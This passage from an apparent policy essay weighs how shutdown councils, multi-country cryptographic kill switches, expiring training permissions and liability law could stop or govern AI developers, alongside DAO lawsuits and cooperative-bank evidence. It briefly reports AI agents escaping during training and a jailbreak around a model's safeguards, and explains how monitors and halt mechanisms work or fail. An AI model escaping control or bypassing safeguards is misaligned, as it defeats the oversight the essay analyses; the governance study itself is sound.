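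If a developer stops ten times for nothing, it loses work, its staff will take the eleventh alarm less seriously, and its owners may abolish the council. OpenAI tries to limit false alarms by having automated investigators examine a suspicious run before anyone receives an alert. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A council without similar technical help would have to either trust the developer's staff or react to rumours.

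Someone could also halt a model to extort money. If three members can stop it and nine must agree to restart it, four members can keep it switched off for as long as they like. At $50 million a day, a ten-day halt would cost $500 million, so those four could demand a large ransom, and a competitor could afford to bribe each of them with $10 million.

But a high threshold makes it easier to block a halt by bribing members. If a halt needs nine of the twelve members, a developer that wants to keep a dangerous model running has to win over only four, because the other eight are too few to order one. It would have to win over ten if a halt needed only three. The best threshold therefore depends on whether bribes to cause a halt or to block one seem more likely. A developer's managers see the members regularly, know them well and may influence their reappointment, so I expect they could pressure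 the council more easily than an outsider could.

The owners can make blackmail less profitable without raising the threshold for a halt. They could publish the name of each member who orders a halt, require written reasons within a day and ask a different body to decide on the restart. They could also let a three-member halt expire after a week unless seven members confirm it. That would limit how long a few corrupt members could blackmail a company, but it would also restart the model if three honest members saw a danger and could not prove it within a week.

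This balance would be much worse if any group of token holders could order a halt, since outsiders can rent votes cheaply. If owners instead elect a council well in advance to make that decision, outsiders can't rent votes to force a particular halt, though someone might still try to buy the election.

### Shutdown keys held by several countries

Bostrom suggests a version in which governments hold the keys. M countries would each use a cryptographic key to send signed messages to an AI company's American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would keep running as long as at least N messages arrived, so any M − N + 1 countries could stop them by not sending their messages.

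With nine countries and N set at four, six countries have to withhold their messages to halt the data centres. If only five do, four messages still arrive and the data centres keep running. This matches Bostrom's illustration, in which any two-thirds of the countries can cause a halt but no single country can.

He aims to deter expropriation, not to prevent accidents. If the US government seized the company, the other countries could shut down what it had taken until it respected their rights as investors. The threat might work even if nobody carried it out. The arrangement has two weaknesses as a safety measure: six governments would have to agree, and the halt could take as long as the interval between messages. Weekly messages would be far too slow to stop an agent like the one that escaped in September, and even with hourly messages, diplomats would have to decide within the hour.

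The interval could be short if computers sent the messages automatically. N could also be higher. At N = 7, any three of the nine countries could stop the data centres, but lost messages would then cause accidental shutdowns. If each country's message has a 5% chance of failing to arrive, fewer than seven get through about 0.8% of the time, or once every 2.3 years with weekly messages. With hourly messages at the same failure rate, this would happen about every five days, so the system would need much more reliable communications. Setting N at 7 would also let any three governments blackmail the company, and some of them might be running rival AI projects.

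Bostrom also briefly mentions a mechanism in which several parties would have to sign an order to disable AI hardware. If the countries can't agree, or someone cuts their communications, that hardware keeps running, whereas hardware that needs regular messages to keep running would stop. Neither mechanism can guarantee a halt, because a government that physically controls a data centre might find a way to bypass the lock.

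### When slow votes make AI safer

Supporters of dispersed ownership can argue that slow voting also slows reckless decisions. A founder who can stop a model with a phone call can release one just as quickly, whereas if owners need a week to approve a release, someone may discover a problem in that time. This is a good argument about decisions to start something, but it fails when the dangerous activity is already under way.

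The harm from a slow vote depends on whether the model is running while the owners decide. Suppose a model would do $20 million of net harm a day. If it is still waiting for approval, a seven-day vote does the public no net harm, and the owners can prevent all of the harm by rejecting the model. If it is already running, the same seven-day vote allows $140 million of harm before the owners can stop it.

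Compound's seven-day process protected users from sudden changes to the software by holding back every new proposal by default. But once the faulty update was in place, the repair was itself a new proposal, so the same process held it back while the payments continued. The update had also been through a vote with the mistake still in it, which shows that a slow procedure gives people time to look for problems but doesn't ensure they find them.

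Voting rules can also count silence as consent. Pahari and colleagues distinguish proactive votes, in which a proposal needs enough support to pass, from reactive ones, in which it passes unless enough people object. Nearly all of the 48 DAOs use proactive votes, but Lido and Frax use reactive ones for some decisions. Both restrict who can make reactive proposals, because an attacker could otherwise wear holders down with an endless series of them. If a developer's owners voted on releases, low turnout would make it easier for a dangerous model to get through under a reactive rule and harder under a proactive one.

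Training, internal use and public release should be considered separately. A developer normally has to act to release a model, so if owners must approve releases, the model stays unreleased until they do. A training run usually continues until someone intervenes. It may also be dangerous before any release, as OpenAI's agents showed when they escaped on 20 September, and an owners' vote on releases would not have stopped them.

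The owners could change this by making permission to train expire. A safety committee might approve each large run for seven days at a time, and the computers would stop unless it renewed the approval. The committee would have to find reasons to continue, and if its members disagreed, training would pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The company would still judge its own documents, but an outside committee could apply the same rule.

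Expiring permissions also have drawbacks. Interrupting a large training run for a week wastes a great deal of money, and the committee may start approving every renewal without reading the evidence. A default to stop can also block safety improvements. If a released model has a flaw that helps people attack computer networks, the corrected version counts as a new release, so the flawed one stays in use during the week it takes to get approval. The owners would need an exception that lets a small group withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards immediately, but not add new capabilities.

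Competition limits what a cautious default can achieve, because owners who take a month to vote on each release while rivals take a day will feel pressure to vote faster. Managers can also delay a release without a vote. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's managers held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but they could have chosen to release it. A vote required by the charter would make managers wait even if they did not want to.

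## Who answers to the law when an AI system has no single owner?

Councils and expiring permissions let a project restrain itself. If they fail, a regulator or court has to step in, and it needs a named party to receive orders, keep records, report incidents and pay for harm.

A single company does all four jobs, but in a token network they can fall to different people. A regulator could write to Bittensor's Foundation, but the miners know what their models did, a validator might be the first to notice an incident, and thousands of token holders have the money. None of them has to act for the others unless the law requires it.

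### How AI laws define the developer

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model by its release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and imminent dangers to life within 24 hours. Those whose annual revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

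New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, and the state's financial regulator will enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two thresholds but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Unlike California's law, it defines "person", and the definition includes associations and any "group of persons acting in concert".

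The European Union's AI Act regulates the "provider", a person or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it gives the provider of such a model additional safety duties. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin fining providers. The rules have no revenue threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

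### Whom would they catch in a token network?

Suppose 2,000 token holders train a model together, and each supplies 10^23 operations. The total is 2 × 10^26, twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one. But both American definitions also require that the "person" used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Each contributor used a thousandth of the American threshold, so none of them alone is a frontier developer.

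New York's definition might let a court add the contributors together. They follow a common plan for a common reward, which sounds like acting in concert, but many of them may never have communicated. A California court would first have to decide whether "person" includes such a group.

The organiser is easier to hold responsible. Covenant AI ran the training of Covenant-72B, so it would be the obvious frontier developer if the model had been large enough. A company that launches a run on other people's computers has "initiated" the training, and a court could well find that it used their computing power. Holding an organiser responsible gets harder if the software starts each new run after a token vote and the original company has dissolved.

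| Law | Threshold | Most likely responsible party | Can it be fined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Whoever launched the run | Only with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Whoever launched the run, or the contributors as a group | Only with revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for the strictest duties | Whoever offers the model in Europe under its own name | Yes, whatever its revenue |

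The revenue threshold protects token networks more than the definitions do. All the new TAO that Bittensor issues in a year would be worth about $440 million at the March 2026 price, which is below the $500 million threshold even if a court treated all of it as one organisation's revenue. A token network could therefore train a model above the compute threshold, ignore its reporting duties and face no penalty under either state's AI law.

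New York's law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that names three contacts. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The group that took over Compound's vote would have appeared under the 5% threshold, if the regulator could see that it controlled all 29 addresses, but not under the 50% threshold.

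A developer must file again whenever ownership of the model changes. If tokens represent shares of the model itself, as in protocol learning, every trade could require a new filing. The regulator can write detailed rules and will presumably need to if such a network ever grows large enough.

California also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contributor who rents out his computer for tokens is probably not an employee, so this part of the law would probably not help him if he warned the state about a model and the network stopped paying him.

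Federal action could replace both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) urges Congress to pass a national law that builds on the state laws and then overrides them. It assigns most duties to "companies", so a law that closely followed its wording could leave the legal position of a network without a company as unclear as it is now.

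### Ooki DAO and the help chat box

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for a DAO in cases about finance. The best known began in 2022, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The founders had operated the platform through an ordinary company and then handed control to token holders.

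Ooki DAO had no address and no agent to accept legal papers. Judge William Orrick let the CFTC deliver them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in its online forum. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022), he later required the CFTC to serve two token holders as well, because the agency knew who they were. Four outside groups objected that the chat box was not a reliable way to notify the holders who had voted. Orrick answered that the DAO had chosen these channels itself and that its members had discussed the lawsuit there at length.

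Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and it lost by default in June 2023. The court held that the DAO was a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading. It also ordered companies that provided web hosting or domain names to shut down the DAO's website, according to the CFTC (2023). In a separate order, the CFTC had found the founders liable for the DAO's debts because they were members.

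A regulator could use the same methods against a token-owned AI project, by sending orders to its forum and pursuing its founders and hosting companies. But removing a website, like halting Bittensor's chain, would leave the contributors' machines running. The ruling is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the DAO offered no defence. Matsumura and Hopkins point out in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that individuals have no legal incentive to appear for a DAO, since anyone who does may become personally liable.

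An earlier lawsuit over the same platform, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, is closer to an AI accident. Users who lost $1.7 million after a phishing attack involving one of the developers sued the DAO and its founders for negligence. The court found it plausible that every token holder was a partner, because every holder allegedly had a right to share the profits.

### Lido and its large investors

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and soon sold them at a loss. He sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. A company that appeared in court to prevent a default argued that Lido was only software and nobody could sue it. The judge disagreed, noting that people ran Lido, which had about 70 employees.

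Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". In November 2024, the judge ruled that Lido, as Samuels described it, fit this definition. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), he let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly helped to govern Lido, and dismissed those against Robot Ventures. The ruling assumed that Samuels's allegations were true, so it did not establish that anyone was a partner.

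The law professor Goldman (2024), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, finds it hard to see a limit on who would count as a partner. If having a vote makes someone a partner, then every token holder is a partner, and Samuels was briefly a partner in the organisation he sued.

### What unlimited liability does to owners

A shareholder can lose only what she paid for her shares, but general partners are personally liable for debts that the partnership cannot pay, so they can also lose their savings and their houses. Personal liability might seem ideal for AI safety, since the owners would have to pay for the harm they cause.

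Suppose token holders vote on a release that should raise the value of their tokens by 20% but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster so large that the victims' claims would exceed everything the owners have. One holder has $1,000 in tokens and $300,000 in savings. An investment firm has $100 million in tokens and $5 billion in other assets.

| Owner | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
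| Small holder with limited liability | $200 | $10 |
| Small holder as a partner, certain to be sued | $200 | $3,010 |
| Small holder as a partner, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sued | $200 | $13 |
| Investment firm as a partner, certain to be sued | $20 million | $51 million |
| Investment firm that holds its tokens through a limited liability company | $20 million | $1 million |

Unlimited liability makes an owner cautious only if victims can find her and she has money to take. It would restrain a well-known investment firm, but thousands of anonymous holders could ignore it. Cautious firms might sell their tokens to people with less to lose, or keep the tokens and limit their exposure, as in the last row. Lawyers Matsumura and Hopkins suggest that holders consider limiting their exposure this way.

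Making people liable for participating also discourages them from voting, and turnout in many DAOs is already only about 5%. A partner is liable for the partnership's debts no matter how she voted, so someone who votes to pause a dangerous model could become as liable as those who voted to run it. According to DL News, critics of the Lido ruling warned that even posting in a forum might make someone liable.

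### Legal wrappers

A DAO can avoid the partnership problem by registering as a legal entity, which lawyers call a wrapper. In 2024, Wyoming created a type of entity for this purpose, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). A DUNA needs at least 100 members. It can own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote.

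This gives regulators a party to sue and lets members vote for a pause without risking their personal assets. A DUNA must have a nonprofit purpose and can't pay dividends, although it may pay members reasonable compensation for services. A network that rewards people for supplying computing power might fit within those rules. A network set up to distribute a frontier model's profits to its owners probably would not, and would need to use a company or another kind of legal entity.

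But a wrapper also limits what victims can collect. If a DUNA with $50 million causes $1 billion of harm, the victims may go without the other $950 million. Ordinary companies create the same problem, and governments could address it in both cases by requiring insurance or a minimum reserve before anyone trains a large model. An insurer that might have to pay $1 billion would also have a reason to inspect the project's safeguards, which few small token holders could do.

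### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it, on national security grounds, to suspend access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was cutting off all users to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

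The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing models for such a reason would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small, but the government had given it no written evidence to the contrary.

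The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day. By then, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a classifier that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws.

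One letter to one company stopped a model with hundreds of millions of users within hours, which is impressively fast for safety oversight. If the model had been helping someone attack hospitals, the public would have wanted it stopped that quickly. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

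Investors in AI tokens cite the same order as a reason for decentralisation. An official who can switch off a model without giving reasons could do so to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, and users abroad have no vote in American elections. The investors argue that decentralisation would prevent such abuse because no one could carry out the order.

But such a network would have the No-Off Problem, so justified orders would fail too. The contributors who run the model would also have found it almost impossible to follow the order to Anthropic, because many of them would be foreign nationals themselves. Anthropic's users lost up to 19 days of access because of a mistaken order. That loss was serious but temporary, while the harm from a dangerous model that nobody can stop may be permanent.

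A law could limit abuse of the power to stop a model without removing that power. It could require written reasons for an order and make the order lapse after seven days unless a court confirmed it. Under such a rule, the government would have had to defend its evidence against Anthropic by 19 June.

### Owning a model and holding its weights

Anthropic already has many shareholders, and the order would have worked just as quickly with 82 million of them, because the government only needed to reach the company that held the weights and ran the servers.

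Concentrated ownership does not help once the weights are public. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which has published the weights of many of its Llama models. He could stop offering a model for download, but he could not delete the copies on other people's computers. If 1,000 people had copies and each independently had a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete them, the chance that every copy would disappear would be about 1 in 23,000.

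The state laws do little to prevent the publication of model weights. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a model available for others to copy is deploying it, so it must publish a report about the model but does not need permission. Someone who downloads the weights and removes the safeguards probably isn't a frontier developer, because they have used very little computing power themselves.

Token holders could therefore own an AI project without making it impossible to regulate, as long as one legal entity held the weights and answered to the authorities. A ban on votes to transfer the weights would help keep them with that entity, as well as helping against hostile buyers. The location of the servers would also matter, because a court order sent to a DUNA with an address in Wyoming might achieve little if the servers were in a country that ignored American courts.

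## Do cooperatives take fewer risks?

A cooperative that trained AI models could be a legal entity that a court can reach, with an address, a board and its own servers. Members cannot trade their votes, so a hostile buyer could not buy up a majority on an exchange. The members elect directors, who appoint managers. Any profit stays in the business or goes to the members as dividends, higher pay or lower prices.

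Research on banks suggests that cooperatives and similar firms take fewer risks than companies with shareholders. But the usual explanation for the American results is that members have very little control over managers, which is not what supporters of cooperative AI want.

### Members who agree and members who don't

The Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), and again in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), that shared ownership works best when the owners want the same things. Owners with different interests spend more time arguing and building coalitions, and make worse decisions. For example, if a new product would earn 51 members of a cooperative $100 each and cost the other 49 members $1,000 each, a majority would approve it, although the members as a whole would lose $43,900.

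Successful cooperatives take care to keep their members alike. Hansmann notes that farmers' marketing cooperatives typically sell a single crop, even though selling several would spread their risks. Employee-owned firms usually belong to one class of worker, such as the drivers of a bus company or the senior lawyers of a law firm. Leading law firms often used to divide their profits strictly by partners' ages, which gave nobody a reason to work harder but avoided arguments.

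Treating everyone equally can make standards hard to enforce. Fast-food restaurants rarely own their chain together, and Hansmann thinks this is because a chain must be ready to expel a restaurant that damages its reputation. Co-owners find it hard to punish one another so severely. An AI cooperative might have the same trouble punishing a popular research team that skipped its safety tests.

Such a cooperative could belong to its staff, its users or the people whose work trained its models. The table's last column uses the earlier formula for purely selfish owners with equal shares.

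| Members | Assumed number | What they might disagree about | Largest harm accepted, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | Release dates, pay, how much testing is enough | 1.64 million |
| People whose work trained the model | 300 million | How to divide the money, whether AI should imitate their work | About 27 |
| Users | 1 billion | Price, privacy, which requests the model should refuse | About 8 |

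The groups that would suffer most of the harm from a global accident would also find it hardest to govern a cooperative. A billion users would include groups as different as hospitals, students and criminals, and most users would never vote. Five thousand employees could meet to make decisions, but they would suffer almost none of the harm.

Even the developer's employees would have less in common with each other than bus drivers do. If the developer failed, a researcher who could quickly find work at a rival would lose little, while a technician in a remote data centre might lose the only good job in the area.

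### Why mutual banks were safer

American savings institutions, or thrifts, offer a rare chance to compare forms of ownership because those with shareholders and those without do the same work under the same rules. Thrifts without shareholders are called mutual thrifts and nominally belong to their depositors.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, expected thrifts with shareholders to take more risks than mutuals. Shareholders keep the profit from a successful gamble, while depositors or the government's deposit insurer bear much of the loss if the thrift collapses. In a mutual, the depositors have a claim to the profits as well as to their deposits. Esty found that profits varied more at thrifts with shareholders from 1982 to 1988. When mutuals converted to stock ownership, they bought riskier assets and their profits became more variable.

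*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), also by Esty, follows two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to stock ownership. The strategy eventually ruined it, but its controlling shareholders still received large payouts. Conversion may not have caused all of the change Esty observed, since regulators in the 1980s encouraged failing thrifts to convert to raise money, and a nearly bankrupt firm has reason to gamble whoever owns it.

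The housing crash of 2007 provided a second test. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, tracked 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts, 743 of them mutuals. By the end of 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals had failed, compared with 11.5% of the thrifts with shareholders.

Part of this difference came from other factors, such as how much capital a thrift had and how badly the crash hit its state. Once Balla and colleagues adjust for these, their results imply a failure rate of about 1.7% for an otherwise average mutual and 4.4% for an otherwise average thrift with shareholders. The adjustment probably removes too much, because it also takes out the effect of loans to property developers. These loans predicted failure more strongly than any other kind of lending, and thrifts with shareholders had chosen to make more of them.

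Balla and colleagues describe a consensus among researchers that mutual thrifts were more careful because their managers are hard to dismiss. Depositors seldom vote, or they sign their votes over to the managers. Managers who avoid disaster can therefore expect to keep their jobs for many years, and they own no shares that would soar if a gamble succeeded. This weak accountability, which partly explains the mutuals' caution, also lets managers overpay themselves or run the thrift badly.

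An AI developer could imitate thrifts by paying its chief executive a fixed salary and making him hard to remove. But a thrift manager gains little except money from a successful gamble, whereas the head of an AI developer may also want fame, power or the satisfaction of building a historic technology first. Secure tenure would make someone with those ambitions more dangerous.

Cooperative banks in other countries have also been stable. Hesse and Čihák (2007), in *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability*, examined 16,577 banks in 29 countries from 1994 to 2004, including 3,072 cooperatives. They scored each bank's safety as

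z = (k + µ) / σ,

where k is its capital and µ its average annual return, both as a percentage of its assets, and σ is the standard deviation of that return. The score counts how many standard deviations the return would have to fall to wipe out the bank's capital. A commercial bank with 9% capital, a 1% return and a standard deviation of 0.5% scores 20. A cooperative with only 6% capital and a 0.4% return scores 32 if its standard deviation is 0.2%.

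The actual cooperative banks followed this pattern, with less capital and lower profits than commercial banks but much steadier returns. Hesse and Čihák think the most likely reason is that cooperatives give their customers good terms in normal years and worse terms in bad ones. If so, the customers absorb the shocks, and the steadier returns do not prove that managers lent more cautiously.

These researchers all measured risk to the bank itself. A bank that lends recklessly usually loses its own money eventually, whereas an AI model could help criminals attack thousands of companies without costing its developer much.

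### Accidents at employee-owned firms

Physical safety seems closer to AI safety than loan losses are, but the evidence in favor of cooperatives is weaker there. The sociologist Leon Grunberg's *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production* (1986) compared ten worker cooperatives in the Pacific Northwest plywood industry with four conventional firms. The cooperatives recorded higher accident rates, but Grunberg concluded that their members tended to over-report accidents, while the conventional firms under-reported them.

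He and two colleagues later tried to avoid this problem by directly surveying 1,285 workers in the wood products industry. *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety* (Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg, 1996) compared cooperatives, conventional firms with and without unions, and firms with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), which holds company shares on the workers' behalf. The cooperatives and ESOP firms were no safer than the others, and on some measures they were worse.

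Grunberg and colleagues discuss the employee-owned firms' shaky finances as a reason for their poor safety records. Owners who fear that their mill will close may keep an old machine running and accept the danger. An AI cooperative losing customers to a faster rival could face a similar temptation. Kardas (1997) replied in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety* that employees who own a firm do not necessarily have much say in running it, so a poor safety record at such a firm doesn't show that giving workers a say fails to improve safety.

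Later studies of employee shareholding are more encouraging. *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time* (Palis and Kruse, 2024) uses American injury reports from 2016 to 2019 to compare about 41,000 workplaces with ESOPs to 212,000 without. After adjusting for industry, size and unions, it finds 9% to 13% fewer injuries and illnesses at the workplaces with ESOPs. At 374 companies that adopted an ESOP, injury rates also fell significantly in the second year after adoption. These results are preliminary. Five big companies, including Walmart and Target, account for 44% of the ESOP workplaces, and Walmart's workers do not control the company.

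A change in accounting rules allowed a stronger test of cause and effect. American companies had to start counting employee stock options as an expense, which made options for ordinary workers less attractive to offer. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) uses this change to show that such options reduce injuries, probably because workers stay longer and cooperate more. The paper also rules out the explanation that workers with options stop reporting hazards.

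Workers can also make a firm safer without owning any of it. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports an experiment involving 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. When researchers encouraged managers and workers to cooperate on safety, accidents became rarer and less severe.

None of this research shows that worker control prevents accidents, because options carry no votes and the firms in the experiment did not change owners. The workers were also protecting themselves from injury and illness, while employees of an AI developer would mostly be protecting strangers and would have to care enough to do so.

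### Two large failures

In June 2013, Britain's Co-operative Bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. The bank belonged to the Co-operative Group, a customer-owned business that also runs supermarkets. The bank and the group commissioned an independent review by Sir Christopher Kelly, published as *Failings in management and governance* (2014).

Kelly traced much of the trouble to the bank's 2009 merger with Britannia, a building society (a British mutual that mainly makes home loans). Britannia also had £3.7 billion in corporate loans, largely for commercial property. The Co-operative Bank gave the riskiest of these loans only a cursory inspection and marked the corporate loans down by £284 million. By June 2013, it had recorded £802 million of losses on them.

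Britannia is evidence against the view that mutuals are naturally cautious. It had more exposure to subprime lending than any other large building society. Its riskier division earned three-quarters of the society's profit in the five years before the merger and funded most of the annual reward paid to members. Members who share in the profit can benefit from risky business just as shareholders do.

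The bank also lost almost £300 million on a failed computer project and had to compensate customers for wrongly selling them insurance. Its board had 22 members just after the merger, few of whom knew much about banking, and Kelly found that the chair plainly lacked the right experience. The bank's regulator had repeatedly warned it. In *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* (2015), the Prudential Regulation Authority added that the bank had not been open with its regulators.

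Kelly blamed how the group had applied cooperative principles, not the principles themselves. Lord Myners, a former City minister whom the group asked to review its governance, reached a similar conclusion in his *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014). Fifteen of the group's directors were "lay" members, but only about 35 people had been eligible for those seats. Members elected local committees, and higher tiers drew their members from lower ones, so a few long-serving activists could dominate. Fewer than one member in 10,000 had a vote on the reforms Myners proposed.

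The group had adopted this structure partly to stop outsiders from taking over the cooperative and breaking it up. The structure did protect against this, but it gave a small circle of insiders power that ordinary members could not easily challenge. An organization can therefore fail the capture test even if outsiders are unlikely to buy it.

Myners also found the kind of disagreement Hansmann's theory predicts. According to a news report archived on News Sniffer, one director told him that some of his colleagues wanted a dividend, while others wanted low prices, good works or free-range chicken.

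Myners recommended a board of experienced outsiders and executives, a separate elected council to hold it to account, and equal votes for all individual members. John Thanassoulis, an economist at Warwick Business School, objected in *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices* that a board with no co-op members on it would be almost impossible to challenge. An AI cooperative would also have to choose between expert directors and directors drawn from its members. It would need directors who understood the models well enough to question the managers, but many people with that knowledge have worked for other AI developers or hope to.

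The second failure was Fagor Electrodomésticos, a worker cooperative that made washing machines and other appliances. It belonged to Mondragon, a federation of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. Fagor borrowed heavily to expand, buying the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005, and its sales fell sharply when Spain's housing boom ended. Other Mondragon cooperatives had supported it for years, but in October 2013 they refused to provide more money, and Fagor entered insolvency proceedings the following month. It employed about 5,600 people worldwide.

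The management scholar Imanol Basterretxea and his colleagues blame Fagor's failure on its governance as well as the recession. They argue that the worker-members on its board lacked the expertise to supervise the managers of such a large and complicated business. The Co-operative Bank's directors, elected by customers rather than workers, had the same weakness.

*The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (2013) reviews studies from several countries in which worker cooperatives failed less often than conventional firms, so two collapses do not prove that cooperatives are fragile. But most cooperatives run simpler businesses than a bank or a multinational manufacturer, and elected members would find a frontier developer harder to supervise than either.

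### Proposals for AI, and their cost

AI cooperatives exist on a small scale. READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, an AI service that transcribes handwritten historical documents. It grew out of an EU-funded research project, and its members include archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers. Nearly all of them want accurate and affordable transcription, which is the sort of agreement Hansmann considers essential. A transcription error is also unlikely to hurt anyone, so we can learn little from READ-COOP about how members would handle a dangerous model.

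Most proposals for frontier developers would keep the company but give other groups some power within it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests worker committees, a council of experts and members of the public, possibly with a board seat, and extra votes for employees. It cites the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which in 2021 gave employees shares with ten times the normal votes. But the Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may not act in the public interest when a few of them stand to earn very large sums.

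Its most useful idea for safety is a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop the company if it broke specific commitments. A single holder could act quickly, and its members would not need a stake in the company's profits. The holder's power would depend on how clearly the commitments defined a danger, because the company could fight a vague definition in court while the model kept running.

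RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues for data equity, which would give the people whose work trains a model a stake in it. The idea appears in a 2021 internal Anthropic memo, made public through a lawsuit, that proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company and giving contributors equity in proportion to what they had supplied. Developers could estimate each source's share from the training data mixture, and the data's total value from how much additional data improves a model.

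No AI company has adopted data equity. RadicalxChange argues that a company cannot afford to give away equity while its competitors train on the same material for free. Writers and photographers could demand equity together, but American antitrust law discourages them from bargaining as a group. RadicalxChange wants Congress to exempt them, as it exempted farmers' cooperatives in 1922. Groups for a single profession, like farmers' cooperatives for a single crop, would have fewer internal disputes than one body for everyone who has written online.

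Data equity is mainly a plan to share money. It would improve safety only if data contributors also received votes or their representatives bargained for safety conditions. Participants in the discussion behind the essay worried that people paid to own AI might instead stop objecting to how companies use it.

The greatest obstacle to a full cooperative is raising capital. Epoch AI's figure for one very large AI site is $30 billion, which would be $6 million for each of 5,000 employees or $300 for each of 100 million users. Hansmann observes that employee ownership suits professions that need little capital, and suggests growing capital needs are one reason many investment banks abandoned it. The Co-operative Bank could not sell shares on the stock market because a mutual owned it, and its owner had to give up 70% of the bank in the rescue.

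A cooperative could sell outsiders a share of its profits without giving them control. American mutual thrifts have been able to do something similar since 1987 by selling a minority stake through a holding company. Of the thrifts that Balla and colleagues studied, 67 had the structure needed to do this. Investors could still refuse to provide the next $30 billion if the members delayed a profitable model.

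If a cooperative succeeded, its wealth would create a different danger. *Cooperative Banks in Europe* (Fonteyne, 2007) describes a cooperative as an endowment that passes from one generation to the next and has no final owner. Managers may spend it on expansion for its own sake, or someone may try to appropriate it. If 5,000 members owned an AI developer worth $1 trillion, they could vote to sell it and receive $200 million each. Visa, once a cooperative owned by banks, later converted to investor ownership. A charter could forbid such a sale, and Esty's results suggest this would matter for safety, since thrifts became riskier after they converted.

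### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

OpenAI tried to raise money from investors without giving them control. In 2023, a non-profit board governed the company, while investors and many employees had claims on its profits but could not elect or dismiss directors. On 17 November, the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and that Altman return. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

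The simplest explanation is that employees signed to protect a sale of their equity. They were about to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis endangered that deal. If this was their motive, a cooperative run by similar people would probably have favoured growth too.

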